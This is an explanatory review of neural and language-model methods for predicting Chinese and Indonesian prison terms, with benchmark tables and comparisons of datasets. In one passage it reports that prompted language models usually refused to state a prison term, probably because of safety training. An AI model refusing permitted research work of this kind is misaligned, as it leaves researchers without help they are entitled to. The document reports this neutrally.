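The bands are probably the main reason for the gap between 78.2% and 39.4%. Merging two neighbouring bands can only raise accuracy, because every correct prediction stays correct and some wrong ones become correct. Zhong and colleagues warn that how contestants divided the terms strongly affected their results. Chen and colleagues used ten bands, three of them for terms of up to a year. Xiao and colleagues don't say how many bands they used, where the boundaries were or how many cases fell in each, so nobody can confirm this explanation from their paper. Their 78.2% is an accuracy, whereas the competition's nearly identical 78.22 is an S score.

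The data differ as well. Xiao and colleagues trained on 26 times as many cases as Chen and colleagues and describe no filter for multiple charges or for life, death and zero terms. More training data can't fully explain the results, because the CNN reached only 57.4% on the million cases from the court website. Zhong, Guo and colleagues used the same network with 11 bands for all three of their results, and the accuracy halved on the competition data, which shows how much the selection of cases can matter by itself.

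The last two rows should match, since both studies describe 82,138 cases from CAIL2018 and ten bands. But accuracy is five points higher in the later study, while macro-F1 falls from 31.05% to 16.08%. The two sets may not contain the same cases, since Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random and count 122 law articles, while Wu and colleagues count 164. *VERDICT* (2026), which also uses ten bands, reports 33.24% for the CNN.

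Comparing a new model with a figure from an older paper could therefore show a five-point gain that has nothing to do with the model. A comparison within one paper is safer, as long as the researchers ran every model themselves. On CJO22, three of the older models have the same scores to two decimal places in both studies, while the CNN's score rises from 27.38% to 34.28%. The later study probably copied those three results and reran the CNN.

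### Are the scores worth chasing?

In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, a position paper for the main conference on computational linguistics, Feng, Li and Ng (2026) accept that the field has made significant advances over the past decade. But they argue that most research tries to improve scores on standard datasets and pays too little attention to long-term progress.

In their 2019 study, Chen, Cai and colleagues trained their model to reduce the logarithmic distance on which the S score is based. This improved every measure, but the S score most. Reducing proportional errors is reasonable, and so is training for the score in a competition, but part of a higher S score can then come from fitting the measure rather than from modelling sentencing better.

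The field was worse off without a common dataset. Xiao and colleagues built CAIL2018 because no good public collection existed, and earlier researchers had worked on particular types of case with methods that were hard to apply elsewhere. But researchers use CAIL2018 in many undocumented versions, a problem they could largely solve by publishing the exact list of test cases and the boundaries of the bands.

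Better documentation wouldn't show whether a model reached its answer for the right reasons. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of tests of language models on legal tasks, recommends checking a model's reasoning and trustworthiness, including bias, as well as its answer.

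## How do word embeddings and recurrent networks turn case facts into a term?

From about 2017 to 2021, the most accurate programs for predicting prison terms from case facts combined word embeddings with neural networks that read text phrase by phrase or word by word. Language models trained on far more text have since surpassed them. Researchers still use the older networks as baselines, and first used them to work out how to build the structure of a legal decision into a model.

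All of these programs split the case facts into words and replace each word with a list of numbers. A neural network then condenses those lists into one list for the whole case, and a final layer converts that list into a sentence range or an exact number of months.

### Turning words into numbers

A theft case from Zhong, Guo and colleagues can illustrate each step. Early one morning in July 2017, a man stole 8,500 yuan in cash and clothes worth 574.2 yuan from a shop in Beijing. The court convicted him of theft under Article 264, which allows up to three years in prison for a "relatively large" amount, and sentenced him to six months.

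Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program such as jieba or THULAC first splits the text into words. Translated into English, the core of the case facts becomes "defendant", "stole", "cash", "8,500" and "yuan".

Each word then gets its word embedding, here a list of 200 numbers that a separate program learned beforehand from the judgments. The usual program is word2vec, which dates from 2013 and comes in two versions. The skip-gram version learns by guessing the neighbours of each word. Given "stole", it should give a high probability to words like "defendant" and "cash". Nasution and Suprapto (2025), in *Court Decision Prediction Model Using Natural Language Processing and Random Forest*, write the quantity that training maximises as

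(1 ÷ T) × Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ)

Here T is the number of words in the collection, wₜ is the word at position t, and j runs over the neighbours on both sides, up to a fixed distance. "Stole" and "pickpocketed" have similar neighbours, so training gives them similar numbers. A network trained on thousands of cases with "stole" can then apply some of what it learned to a case with "pickpocketed".

The other version, called continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), predicts the middle word from its neighbours. GloVe, another program, builds embeddings from counts of how often words occur together in the whole collection. FastText adds up the embeddings of a word's parts, such as short runs of letters, so it can handle words that were rare or missing in its training text, including misspelled ones.

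This scheme handles amounts of money poorly. The program treats "8,500" as another word, with an embedding that depends on the words around it. The network isn't given the information that 8,500 is more than 3,000. Zhong, Guo and colleagues also gave separate embeddings only to words that occurred at least 25 times, which an unusual amount like 574.2 probably didn't. No step adds the value of the cash and the clothes to get 9,074.2 yuan, the figure that matters to the court.

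### Condensing the words into a case

A convolutional network (CNN) slides a set of filters along the text. A filter that covers three words calculates one number for each group of three:

c = W · x + b

Here x is the three embeddings laid end to end, and W and b are numbers that the network learns. The theft sentence has three such groups: "defendant stole cash", "stole cash 8,500" and "cash 8,500 yuan". If a filter gives them 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, the network keeps only the highest, 1.4. It can therefore detect that a pattern occurs but not how often, so five similar thefts may give much the same result as one. Zhong, Guo and colleagues' network ends up with 256 numbers for the case.

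A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a memory after each one. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997, controls this memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content

For example, one slot in the memory might record whether a theft has taken place. It starts at 0. At "stole", the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 0.9 and the new content is 1, so the slot rises to 0.9. At "cash", the forget gate is still 1 and the input gate is 0, so the slot stays at 0.9. These numbers are invented, and real slots rarely have such a clear meaning. A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of the memory the network passes on.

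The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with no separate memory. It uses one gate, z, to mix old and new:

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × new content

Another gate controls how much of the old state goes into the new content. Many models run two LSTMs or GRUs, one from each end of the text, so that the numbers for "stole" also reflect what comes later, such as the defendant returning the money.

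The simplest way to represent the whole case is to take the network's state after the last word, but by then much of a long text may have faded. Attention instead takes a weighted average of the states at every word. The network gives each word a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(score of j) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words

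If "stole" scores 1, "cash" 0 and "8,500" 2, their weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the amount dominates the average. Hierarchical models take a weighted average twice, first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences in the case.

Models with attention still limit the length of the text. Zhong, Guo and colleagues used at most 32 sentences of 128 words each and cut off the rest.

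Reading the case facts in order has improved predictions of prison terms surprisingly little. On a million cases that Zhong, Guo and colleagues took from the court website, a hierarchical LSTM, which reads text in order, placed 56.1% of terms in the correct band, and a CNN placed 57.4%. In the 2019 study by Chen, Cai and colleagues, the two types of network were almost level, at 67.3 and 67.2 on the S score, the 2018 competition's measure based on proportional error.

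### The output layer

To predict a band, the final layer uses softmax again to give each band a probability. For the theft, it might give 0.5 to "up to six months", 0.3 to "six to nine months" and 0.2 to the other bands combined, so the program would correctly choose the first.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct band. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, whether the other 0.5 goes to the neighbouring band or to "more than ten years". Training therefore does not directly penalise distant misses more than near ones, although the bands have a natural order.

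### What the 2018 competition showed

Contestants tried most of these designs in the CAIL2018 competition, which attracted 601 teams. The table shows the final-stage results that Zhong and colleagues report for four of them. Micro-F1, unlike macro-F1, pools all cases before calculating the score, so common charges dominate it.

| Team | Articles, micro-F1 | Articles, macro-F1 | Charges, micro-F1 | Charges, macro-F1 | Prison terms, S score |
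|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nevermore | 0.958 | 0.781 | 0.962 | 0.836 | 77.57 |
| HFL | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.958 | 0.811 | 77.70 |
| xlzhang | 0.952 | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.811 | 69.64 |
| DG | 0.945 | 0.717 | 0.949 | 0.755 | 76.18 |

The best teams predicted the article and the charge correctly in the great majority of cases, but were much less reliable on rare articles and charges. The highest prison-term score in the final-stage results is 77.70, but the report's text gives the best score as 78.22.

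Predicting charges well did little to help a team predict prison terms. HFL and xlzhang had the same scores on charges but were eight points apart on prison terms, and DG, the weakest of the four on charges, was close to the top on terms. The teams' results on terms probably differed because of how they handled the term itself.

Most contestants chose among bands of sentence length because they found that simple linear regression did worse. The most useful addition was facts extracted with hand-written rules, such as the sum of money involved, which makes sense because embeddings represent amounts badly. Zhong and colleagues explain that prison terms depend on many explicit facts rather than on the general meaning of the text.

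Across the three tasks, contestants also improved their results by training their embeddings on more legal text, repeating rare cases or dropping common ones to balance the data, and averaging the predictions of several networks. Another improvement came from using ELMo (2018), a program that recalculates a word's numbers for each sentence, whereas word2vec gives a word the same numbers everywhere. ELMo was an early step towards the pre-trained language models that later replaced these networks.

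### A separate term for each charge

A case often includes several charges, and their facts may be mixed together. Chen, Cai and colleagues designed their Deep Gating Network to predict a term for each charge separately. In the case of a man who fought in a bar and then bit a police officer, the fight matters for the charge of creating disturbances and the bite for the charge of obstructing public affairs.

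The network receives the case description and one charge at a time. Like each word, each charge has its own list of numbers. The network consists of three identical blocks, and each block has two steps. First, a two-way LSTM reads the text. Then a gate filters the result for each word:

gate = sigmoid(W · [word; charge] + b)

output = gate × word

The brackets join the word's numbers and the charge's numbers into one list, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate has a separate value for each number in the word's list. As an invented example, suppose one of the numbers for "bit" is 0.8. The gate might be 0.95 for the charge of obstructing public affairs, which leaves 0.76, and 0.1 for the charge of creating disturbances, which leaves 0.08. The next block takes the filtered text as input, so it can combine the words that remain, even if they were far apart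 in the original.

After the third block, a CNN with filters one to five words wide condenses the text into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a prison term in months. Accuracy rose with each added block up to the third and then fell, probably because deeper networks memorised the training cases.

The Deep Gating Network predicts months directly, although the 2018 contestants had done better with bands. It differs from an ordinary regression mainly in its loss and in the network before the final layer. An ordinary regression minimizes the squared error in months, so long sentences dominate the training. Chen, Cai and colleagues instead apply a Huber loss to δ, the logarithmic distance used to calculate the S score. The loss is ½δ² when δ is below 1 and δ − ½ when it is larger. Above 1 it grows more slowly than the squared error would, so a few extreme cases can't dominate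 the training.

If the real term is 12 months and the prediction is 9, the squared error is 9. If the real term is 120 months and the prediction is 100, the squared error is 400, or 44 times as much. With the log-Huber loss, the figures are 0.034 and 0.016, so the error on the long sentence counts about half as much as the error on the short one. In tests on several networks, this loss did better than squared error, absolute error or an ordinary Huber loss.

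The program calculates the total sentence by averaging the longest predicted term and the sum of the predicted terms, so two terms of 12 months give 18 months. Chinese law lets the court choose a total between the longest term and the sum, so averaging adds errors of its own. If the court in the bar case had chosen 14 months, the program's total of 18 would be 29% too high, even if it had predicted both separate terms exactly.

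The researchers trained the network on 190,000 of their 238,749 cases, which cover 157 charges. They used the prosecutor's accusation as the case description, which is closer to what a lawyer has before a trial than the facts in a finished judgment. But the charges came from the judgment, so the network never received a charge that the court later changed.

| Prediction | Model | S score | Within 20% | Exactly right |
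|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term for each charge | LSTM with attention | 66.49 | 33.89% | 7.72% |
| Term for each charge | TNet | 73.94 | 39.89% | 8.06% |
| Term for each charge | Deep Gating Network | 76.48 | 42.61% | 8.92% |
| Total term | CNN | 67.24 | 35.58% | 8.41% |
| Total term | LSTM followed by CNN | 69.56 | 35.75% | 8.54% |
| Total term | Deep Gating Network | 75.74 | 40.43% | 8.64% |

The researchers adapted the other models for separate charges from sentiment analysis, where a program might have to recognize that a restaurant review praises the food but complains about the service. All of them received the charge as input. The best of them, TNet, came within about 2.5 points of the Deep Gating Network's S score.

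The Deep Gating Network's lead is wider on total terms, but part of it probably comes from having the list of charges, since the CNN and the LSTM in that comparison read only the case description. Almost 60% of the total terms it predicted were still more than 20% away from the real ones. Chen, Cai and colleagues traced some of the remaining errors to information missing from the accusation.

### Predicting the article, the charge and the term together

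A judge decides which law article applies before deciding the term, so several models are designed to use one prediction to help make the next. The simplest approach is multi-task learning. One network encodes the facts, and three output layers use that encoding to predict the article, the charge and the term. Training reduces the sum of the three losses. In this design, the predictions don't affect each other directly.

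TopJudge, which Zhong, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts the article, the charge and the term in that order. A CNN encodes the facts, and then a separate LSTM unit handles each decision. The unit for the charge starts from the final state of the unit for the article, and the unit for the term starts from the states of the decisions it depends on. In the theft case, the term unit would start from a state that already reflects the predictions of Article 264 and theft.

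The units pass on lists of numbers rather than a single label, so the charge unit can still predict the right charge when the article unit has no clear top prediction. The researchers compared this with a pipeline of three separate networks, each given the labels that the earlier ones predicted.

| Model | Court website, accuracy | Court website, macro-F1 | Peking University database, accuracy | Peking University database, macro-F1 |
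|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, term only | 57.4% | 22.7% | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Pipeline | 58.2% | 26.8% | 58.2% | 27.1% |
| CNN, multi-task | 58.7% | 29.4% | 58.4% | 28.9% |
| TopJudge | 58.8% | 32.8% | 57.8% | 31.8% |

For prison terms, TopJudge's accuracy was almost the same as the multi-task CNN's on one dataset and slightly lower on the other. Its macro-F1 was about three points higher on both, so it was better at the less common terms. The small effect on accuracy is to be expected, because most models already predict the article correctly, and Article 264 allows any term up to three years for an ordinary theft, a range that covers several bands.

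*Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network* (2019) added connections in the other direction, so that the predicted charge could also be used to check the predicted article. Similarly, if the program predicted eight years under an article with a three-year maximum, the mismatch could lead it to revise its prediction of the article.

### Telling similar offences apart

Some law articles are almost identical. Article 163 punishes company employees who take bribes, while Article 385 punishes state officials who do the same. The punishments differ, so a program that confuses the two articles may also predict a term in the wrong range.

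*Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2020) introduced a model called LADAN to deal with this. LADAN groups articles with similar wording, then subtracts what each article shares with the others in its group from that article's list of numbers. For the bribery articles, this largely cancels out "taking advantage of his position" and leaves the words about state officials or company employees. LADAN then processes the facts a second time, using these differences to direct its attention. In a case where a company manager accepted 40,000 yuan, the attention should go to the words describing his job.

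LADAN predicted the correct band for 38.29% of prison terms, with a macro-F1 of 32.65%, on a smaller set of CAIL2018 cases. Without the grouping and the subtraction, its accuracy fell to that of an ordinary recurrent network with attention.

The same team later found that LADAN's groups could become unreliable during training. If the data contain far more cases of accepting bribes than of giving them, the network may start to treat givers as takers, although the wording of the law clearly separates the two. In *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced D-LADAN, which adds a memory that tracks which articles the network has learned to treat as similar and extends the subtraction to those.

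NeurJudge (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the facts instead of comparing the articles, based on the idea that judges use different parts of the facts for different decisions. In the theft case, taking goods from a shop determines the charge, while the amount matters more for the length of the sentence. NeurJudge uses its prediction for one decision to separate the facts into such groups, called circumstances, and then uses the relevant group to predict the next decision.

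Xu and colleagues tested these models on two selections of CAIL2018 cases, one with about 102,000 training cases and the other with about 1.59 million. They divided prison terms into 11 bands. The figures are averages of ten runs per model and cover prison terms only.

| Model | Smaller set, accuracy | Smaller set, macro-F1 | Larger set, accuracy | Larger set, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, multi-task | 35.40% | 29.86% | 55.43% | 39.89% |
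| Recurrent network with attention, multi-task | 36.17% | 31.40% | 57.38% | 42.00% |
| TopJudge | 36.29% | 29.43% | 57.34% | 44.05% |
| Bi-Feedback Network | 36.02% | 29.85% | 58.14% | 41.39% |
| LADAN | 38.29% | 32.65% | 59.66% | 46.93% |
| NeurJudge | 38.90% | 34.58% | 60.19% | 47.97% |
| D-LADAN | 40.97% | 36.89% | 60.92% | 49.94% |

On the smaller set, TopJudge and the Bi-Feedback Network, which follow the order of the legal decision, were no more accurate than an ordinary recurrent network with attention, and their macro-F1 was lower. LADAN and NeurJudge were two or three points more accurate than the recurrent network. The team that made the comparison also developed LADAN and D-LADAN, so it had more reason to get the best results from its own models than from the others.

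Accuracy depended far more on the dataset than on the model. Every model was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the larger set, which had more training cases but also different test cases, while the best and worst models on either set were less than six points apart. On the larger set, every model predicted the charge correctly in more than 95% of cases, but none placed more than 61% of terms correctly.

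### Adding up the money

A model that reads the facts more carefully still has trouble with amounts. In fraud and theft, the term depends heavily on the total, but the amounts that make it up may be spread over many sentences, among dates, prices and sums unrelated to the crime. *Exploiting Contrastive Learning and Numerical Evidence for Confusing Legal Judgment Prediction* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate program to find the amounts that belong to the crime and add them up. In the theft case, the program should add 8,500 and 574.2 to get 9,074.2 yuan, and ignore the 24 in "July 24".

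This program needs training examples with the relevant amounts marked. The researchers' 3,275 training cases gave only the total, so they used an algorithm to search each text for sentences whose amounts add up to it. They then marked the amounts in those sentences automatically. The method can make mistakes if two combinations give the same sum, but it avoids marking thousands of cases by hand.

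The total then needs a form that the network can use. An LSTM, trained only on pairs of numbers, turns each amount into a list, with the aim that the distance between two lists matches the relative difference between the amounts:

distance ≈ 2 × |x − y| ÷ (x + y)

The distance between the embeddings of 8,500 and 9,074.2 yuan should be about 0.07, and between those of 8,500 and 50,000 yuan about 1.42. This lets the network take account of the size of an amount, which ordinary embeddings don't capture. The final layer, which predicts the term, receives the amount's embedding along with its usual information about the case.

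The same paper also uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar lists of numbers to cases of the same kind and different lists to others. Two thefts have the same charge but may have very different terms, so giving them similar lists helps the network predict the charge but can make its predicted terms less accurate. The researchers tested contrastive learning on LADAN, which had reached a macro-F1 of 34.28% for terms in their own run. Grouping cases by article, charge and term separately raised the score only to 34.43%, while grouping only the cases that matched on all three raised it to 35.71%.

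Gan and colleagues report F1 gains of up to 3.73 points on cases where numbers matter and up to 1.6 points on cases that are easily confused. Extracting the amount is useful, but it can't replace the legal rules, because the network can't determine from the amount alone which province's threshold applies.

### Evidence from Indonesia

*Hybrid Deep Learning for Legal Text Analysis* (Ibrahim, Handoyo and Anggreainy, 2024) uses similar networks to predict the punishment in years from 22,447 Indonesian court rulings. The best model passes each ruling through a CNN and, in parallel, a two-way LSTM with attention, then joins the two results. It reached an R-squared of 0.589.

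The model did best when it kept only the most frequent 30% of words and replaced the rest with an "unknown" marker. With the full vocabulary, R-squared fell to 0.517. Rare words in these rulings include many typing errors and words run together when the PDF files were converted, and correcting these raised the full-vocabulary score to 0.555. Summarising the rulings first made predictions worse. The R-squared of one simpler model, a support vector machine, fell from 0.486 to 0.368, presumably because the summaries left out details that affected the sentence.

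The ranking of the eight designs that Ibrahim and colleagues compared changed with the vocabulary. With the full vocabulary, a two-way LSTM with attention was the best, at 0.575, and the combined model was the worst. With the reduced vocabulary, the combined model came first, by less than 0.01.

An earlier study, *Predicting the Category and the Length of Punishment in Indonesian Courts* (Nuranti, Yulianti and Husin, 2022), had reported a higher figure, an R-squared of 0.672, using a CNN with attention and terms measured in years. R-squared was 0.608 with terms in months and 0.444 in days. Converting the same predictions from years to days wouldn't change R-squared, so the network must have learned differently each time, perhaps because small numbers are easier to train on or because the terms were rounded.

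Nasution and Suprapto did better still without using a neural network to process the text. They counted words and phrases of up to five words, gave more weight to those unusual in the collection, and predicted the term with a random forest. Their R-squared was 0.796, and the average error was 246 days, or about eight months. R-squared fell to 0.519 when they used word2vec embeddings instead, and to 0.508 with FastText. They also found that CBOW worked better than skip-gram for sorting cases by severity, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found skip-gram better for predicting the term.

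Averaging embeddings blurs exact phrases, and Indonesian rulings contain many standard ones, such as the legal category of a drug. But some of those phrases may reveal the prison term. Ibrahim and colleagues' input included the prosecution's demand, which in Indonesia normally proposes a sentence, and the judges' legal considerations. When Nasution and Suprapto removed one section at a time, accuracy fell most when they removed the legal facts or the judges' considerations. A lawyer who wanted a prediction before the judgment wouldn't have the judges' considerations, because the judges write them when they decide the case.

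## What did pre-trained and fine-tuned language models change?

The recurrent networks that led the field until about 2021 had to learn language mostly from the judgments themselves. Pre-trained language models learn much of it beforehand from a large body of general text. Legal researchers then fine-tune them by training them further on past cases and their prison sentences.

Pre-trained and fine-tuned language models clearly improved the prediction of charges, but improved the prediction of prison terms only slightly. In 2026 Chen and colleagues compared 21 methods on the same Chinese cases. BERT, the best known of the early pre-trained models, placed 42.34% of prison terms in the correct band, while a method based mostly on word counts placed 42.05%.

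### How pre-training works

Google released BERT in 2018. Its developers took a collection of books and encyclopedia articles, hid about 15% of the words and trained the network to guess them, so nobody had to label the text by hand. Given "the defendant ___ 8,500 yuan from the shop", it should give "stole" a high probability and "painted" a low one. To guess well across billions of words, the network has to learn some grammar and how events usually go together.

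BERT uses attention, as some recurrent models do, but it processes all the words at once instead of in order. Each layer updates the numbers that represent a word using a weighted average of the numbers for all the words in the text, with more weight on the more relevant words. The numbers for "8,500" can therefore depend directly on those for "yuan" and "stole", however far apart the words are.

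Researchers fine-tune BERT to predict prison terms by adding an output layer like the one in the recurrent models and continuing to train it on past cases. This slightly adjusts the numbers throughout the network. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on more text with a better routine.

Other teams pre-trained models on legal text. Legal-BERT was trained on legislation, contracts and court cases, according to *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), and Lawformer was trained on Chinese legal documents. This doesn't seem to have improved predictions of prison terms. In *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024), Deng, Mao and colleagues tested Lawformer and BERT, a general model, on 1,120 Chinese cases. BERT predicted about 31.7% of terms correctly and Lawformer about 30.4%, a difference of some 15 cases that could easily be due to chance.

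### Old and new methods on the same cases

Chen and colleagues trained their models on CAIL2018 cases and tested them on other cases from that collection and on the later judgments in CJO22. The table shows some of their results for prison terms, grouped into ten bands. Qwen3 is a family of Chinese language models. The number after the name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

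| Method | CAIL2018, accuracy | CAIL2018, macro-F1 | CJO22, accuracy | CJO22, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 42.05% | 26.66% | 33.16% | 20.01% |
| CNN | 39.39% | 16.08% | 34.28% | 13.79% |
| TopJudge | 35.70% | 17.63% | 27.14% | 17.94% |
| BERT | 42.34% | 22.64% | 33.57% | 16.47% |
| RoBERTa | 42.12% | 23.08% | 35.34% | 19.27% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 11.38% | 8.72% | 15.14% | 11.28% |
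| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.57% | 16.73% | 22.67% | 18.87% |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 28.16% | 18.70% | 29.03% | 20.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, answer only | 38.05% | 26.82% | 37.28% | 27.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 41.84% | 22.31% | 37.63% | 19.87% |
| MSR2 (Chen and colleagues' own method) | 46.18% | 28.84% | 44.29% | 28.07% |

The word-count program represents each case by how often each word occurs, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A support vector machine is then trained to separate the bands by the widest margin. The program ignores word order, so it represents "the victim forgave the defendant" and "the defendant forgave the victim" identically.

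BERT predicted about 24 more of some 8,200 CAIL2018 test cases correctly than this program did. Word counts scored higher than BERT, RoBERTa and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on macro-F1, which gives rare sentence lengths as much weight as common ones. Only the 235-billion-parameter model and MSR2 beat word counts on that measure. TopJudge, which follows the order of a court's decisions, was less accurate than the plain CNN.

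### Why word counts are hard to beat

Deng and colleagues found that going from BERT to a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters raised accuracy on charges from 64.6% to 74.1%, but accuracy on prison terms only from 31.7% to 32.0%.

A charge can depend on the meaning of the whole story, including the defendant's job and intent. The prison term depends more on explicit facts, as the 2018 competition had suggested. Words like "surrendered", "forgave" and "repeat offender" mark many of these facts, and a program can count those words without understanding the surrounding sentences.

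Some factors that determine the prison term aren't in the text, such as the provincial threshold in the Hunan timber fraud. Like the earlier networks, BERT has no built-in way to add up sums of money.

Extra training can also make prison-term predictions worse. Deng and colleagues trained their model for ten passes through the data. Its scores on charges and law articles rose and then levelled off, but most of its scores on prison terms fell noticeably after the third pass. They attribute this to judicial discretion, which can spread similar cases over several sentence bands. A model trained repeatedly on the same cases then starts to memorise each judge's particular choice, which does not help it predict new cases.

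Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for a single pass over the training data, which may have been too little. They chose their settings partly to limit computing and didn't test many alternatives, so a better-tuned Qwen3-8B might have beaten the word-count model by a few points.

### Asking a model without training it

BERT gives a probability for each band of sentence lengths. A large language model such as Qwen3 writes text, so a user can describe a case and ask for the sentence without first training it on legal data. Without fine-tuning, the small models did very badly. Qwen3-8B picked the right band 11.38% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing at random among the ten bands. Larger versions did better, with the 32-billion-parameter model reaching 26.49% and the 235-billion-parameter model 38.05%.

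Researchers have tried to improve the answers by telling the model how to reason. One approach uses the legal syllogism, in which the law is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. In the Beijing shop theft, the law punishes stealing a "relatively large" amount with up to three years in prison, the man stole such an amount, so he faces up to three years. This reasoning gives the sentencing range but doesn't determine the sentence within that range. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the syllogism with the steps judges follow in sentencing.

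Asking for the reasoning before the answer nearly doubled the accuracy of the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only 1.2 points, and its macro-F1 fell slightly. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the 235-billion-parameter model.

The models that Deng and colleagues prompted usually refused to give a precise prison term, probably because of their safety training, so the researchers dropped prison terms from that part of the study. A low score for an unadapted model may therefore partly reflect refusals to answer.

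The ADAPT method was designed to stop language models from confusing similar charges. The model first answers questions about the facts, covering who the defendant is, what he did, what resulted, which interest the crime harmed and what he intended. It then lists the most likely charges, checks each against those answers and gives its prediction.

To teach a 7-billion-parameter model to reason this way, the team gave a 72-billion-parameter model the correct outcomes, had it write out the reasoning that leads to them, and trained the small model on these examples. The small model reached 37.9% on prison terms, against 32.0% when trained only on cases and outcomes. Training it on general step-by-step reasoning, produced in a similar way, gave 31.5%. The researchers found that this general reasoning mostly restated the plain facts.

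Removing the part of the training that dealt with sentencing factors lowered accuracy on prison terms to 36.0% but barely changed accuracy on charges. This is consistent with the law, under which surrendering to the police shortens a sentence but doesn't affect whether the crime was theft.

### Fine-tuning a large model cheaply

Adjusting all 8 billion parameters of a model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and LoRA leaves each table W as it is and learns a correction to it, in the form of two narrow tables multiplied together:

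adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original before training. Deng and colleagues used this width of 32, though they also retrained the layer that chooses the next word.

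One pass of LoRA fine-tuning on the cases raised Qwen3-8B from 11.38% to 41.84% on CAIL2018, and Llama3-8B, a similar model from Meta, from 12.54% to 37.15%. On this collection, a small fine-tuned model did better than one almost thirty times its size without fine-tuning. But 41.84% is about what word counts achieve, with a lower macro-F1. The model probably learned mainly the usual sentence length for each offence.

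### Looking up the law and earlier cases

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents along with the case facts. In PLJP, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on the Hunan fraud, these documents are earlier cases. Smaller models trained on judgments find candidate precedents, and a large language model uses these and the new case to make the prediction.

Chen and colleagues ran PLJP with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it predicted 27.53% of prison terms correctly on CAIL2018. *VERDICT* reports 38.24% for PLJP on a different selection of CAIL2018 cases. This 11-point gap for the same method makes it hard to say how much precedents help.

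Adding search alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 20.57% to 28.16%. Chen and colleagues gave it four sources: 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, 200 official sentencing guidelines from different provinces and cities, and their collection of 10.7 million judgments. They searched the judgments and guidelines with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 suits offence names and sums of money, which need an exact match. They searched the statutes by comparing lists of numbers that represent the query and each provision, which can also find passages that say the same thing in other words. They combined both methods for the books.

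The collection of judgments could easily include the test cases and their sentences, which would give the model the answers. The researchers say they inspected all the sources to prevent this, but they don't explain how.

### Training a model to search as it reasons

Chen and colleagues' own method, MSR2, trains Qwen3-8B to decide what to look up. The model writes an initial analysis and a list of sentencing factors. When it needs a rule, it writes a query and names a source, such as statutes or guidelines, and a search program returns the top three results. The model uses these to continue its analysis, searches again if necessary for up to eight rounds, and then gives an exact prison term. In the Hunan case, it searched the guidelines twice, once for the fraud threshold and once for the sentence reduction for forgiveness.

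The model learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries things out and a score tells it how well it did. The score combines two rewards:

total reward = 0.8 × outcome reward + 0.2 × factor reward

The outcome reward is 1 if the term falls in the correct band and 0 otherwise. For the factor reward, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rates from 1 to 10 how well the case facts support the listed sentencing factors, and the program rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. The factor reward is included because a model can reach the right band by bad reasoning. If the model answers 36 months and that is in the correct band, its total reward is 0.96 with a factor reward of 0.8, but 0.82 with a factor reward of 0.1.

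The model attempts each case eight times, and the training procedure, GRPO, compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of the eight attempts reach the correct band and all eight factor lists get 0.8. Those two attempts then score 0.96 and the other six score 0.16, so the average is 0.36 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The advantage is about 1.7 for each good attempt and −0.6 for each bad one. Training makes the words of the good attempts more likely and those of the bad ones less likely. It skips the text that the search returned, because the model didn't write it.

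MSR2 had the best accuracy on both datasets, with 46.18% on CAIL2018 and 44.29% on CJO22. It beat the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B by 4.3 and 6.7 points, but the two models differed in several ways. The fine-tuned model couldn't search, and it was trained to reproduce the text of correct answers, whereas most of MSR2's reward in training came from the accuracy measure used in the test. MSR2's lead is smaller on macro-F1, where it scored 28.07% on CJO22 and the unadapted 235-billion-parameter model scored 27.29%.

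To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers tested two reduced versions on CJO22, one without the factor reward and one that could search only statutes.

| Training step | Full method | No factor reward | Statutes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.03% | 29.03% | 28.09% |
| 40 | 35.92% | 33.04% | 32.69% |
| 80 | 35.57% | 34.51% | 34.39% |
| 100 | 37.40% | 33.51% | 35.10% |
| 120 | 38.40% | 35.51% | 34.22% |
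| 140 | 38.40% | 36.22% | 35.10% |

Before training, the guidelines, books and precedents added less than one point over statutes alone. By step 140 they added 3.3 points, so the model apparently had to learn how to use them.

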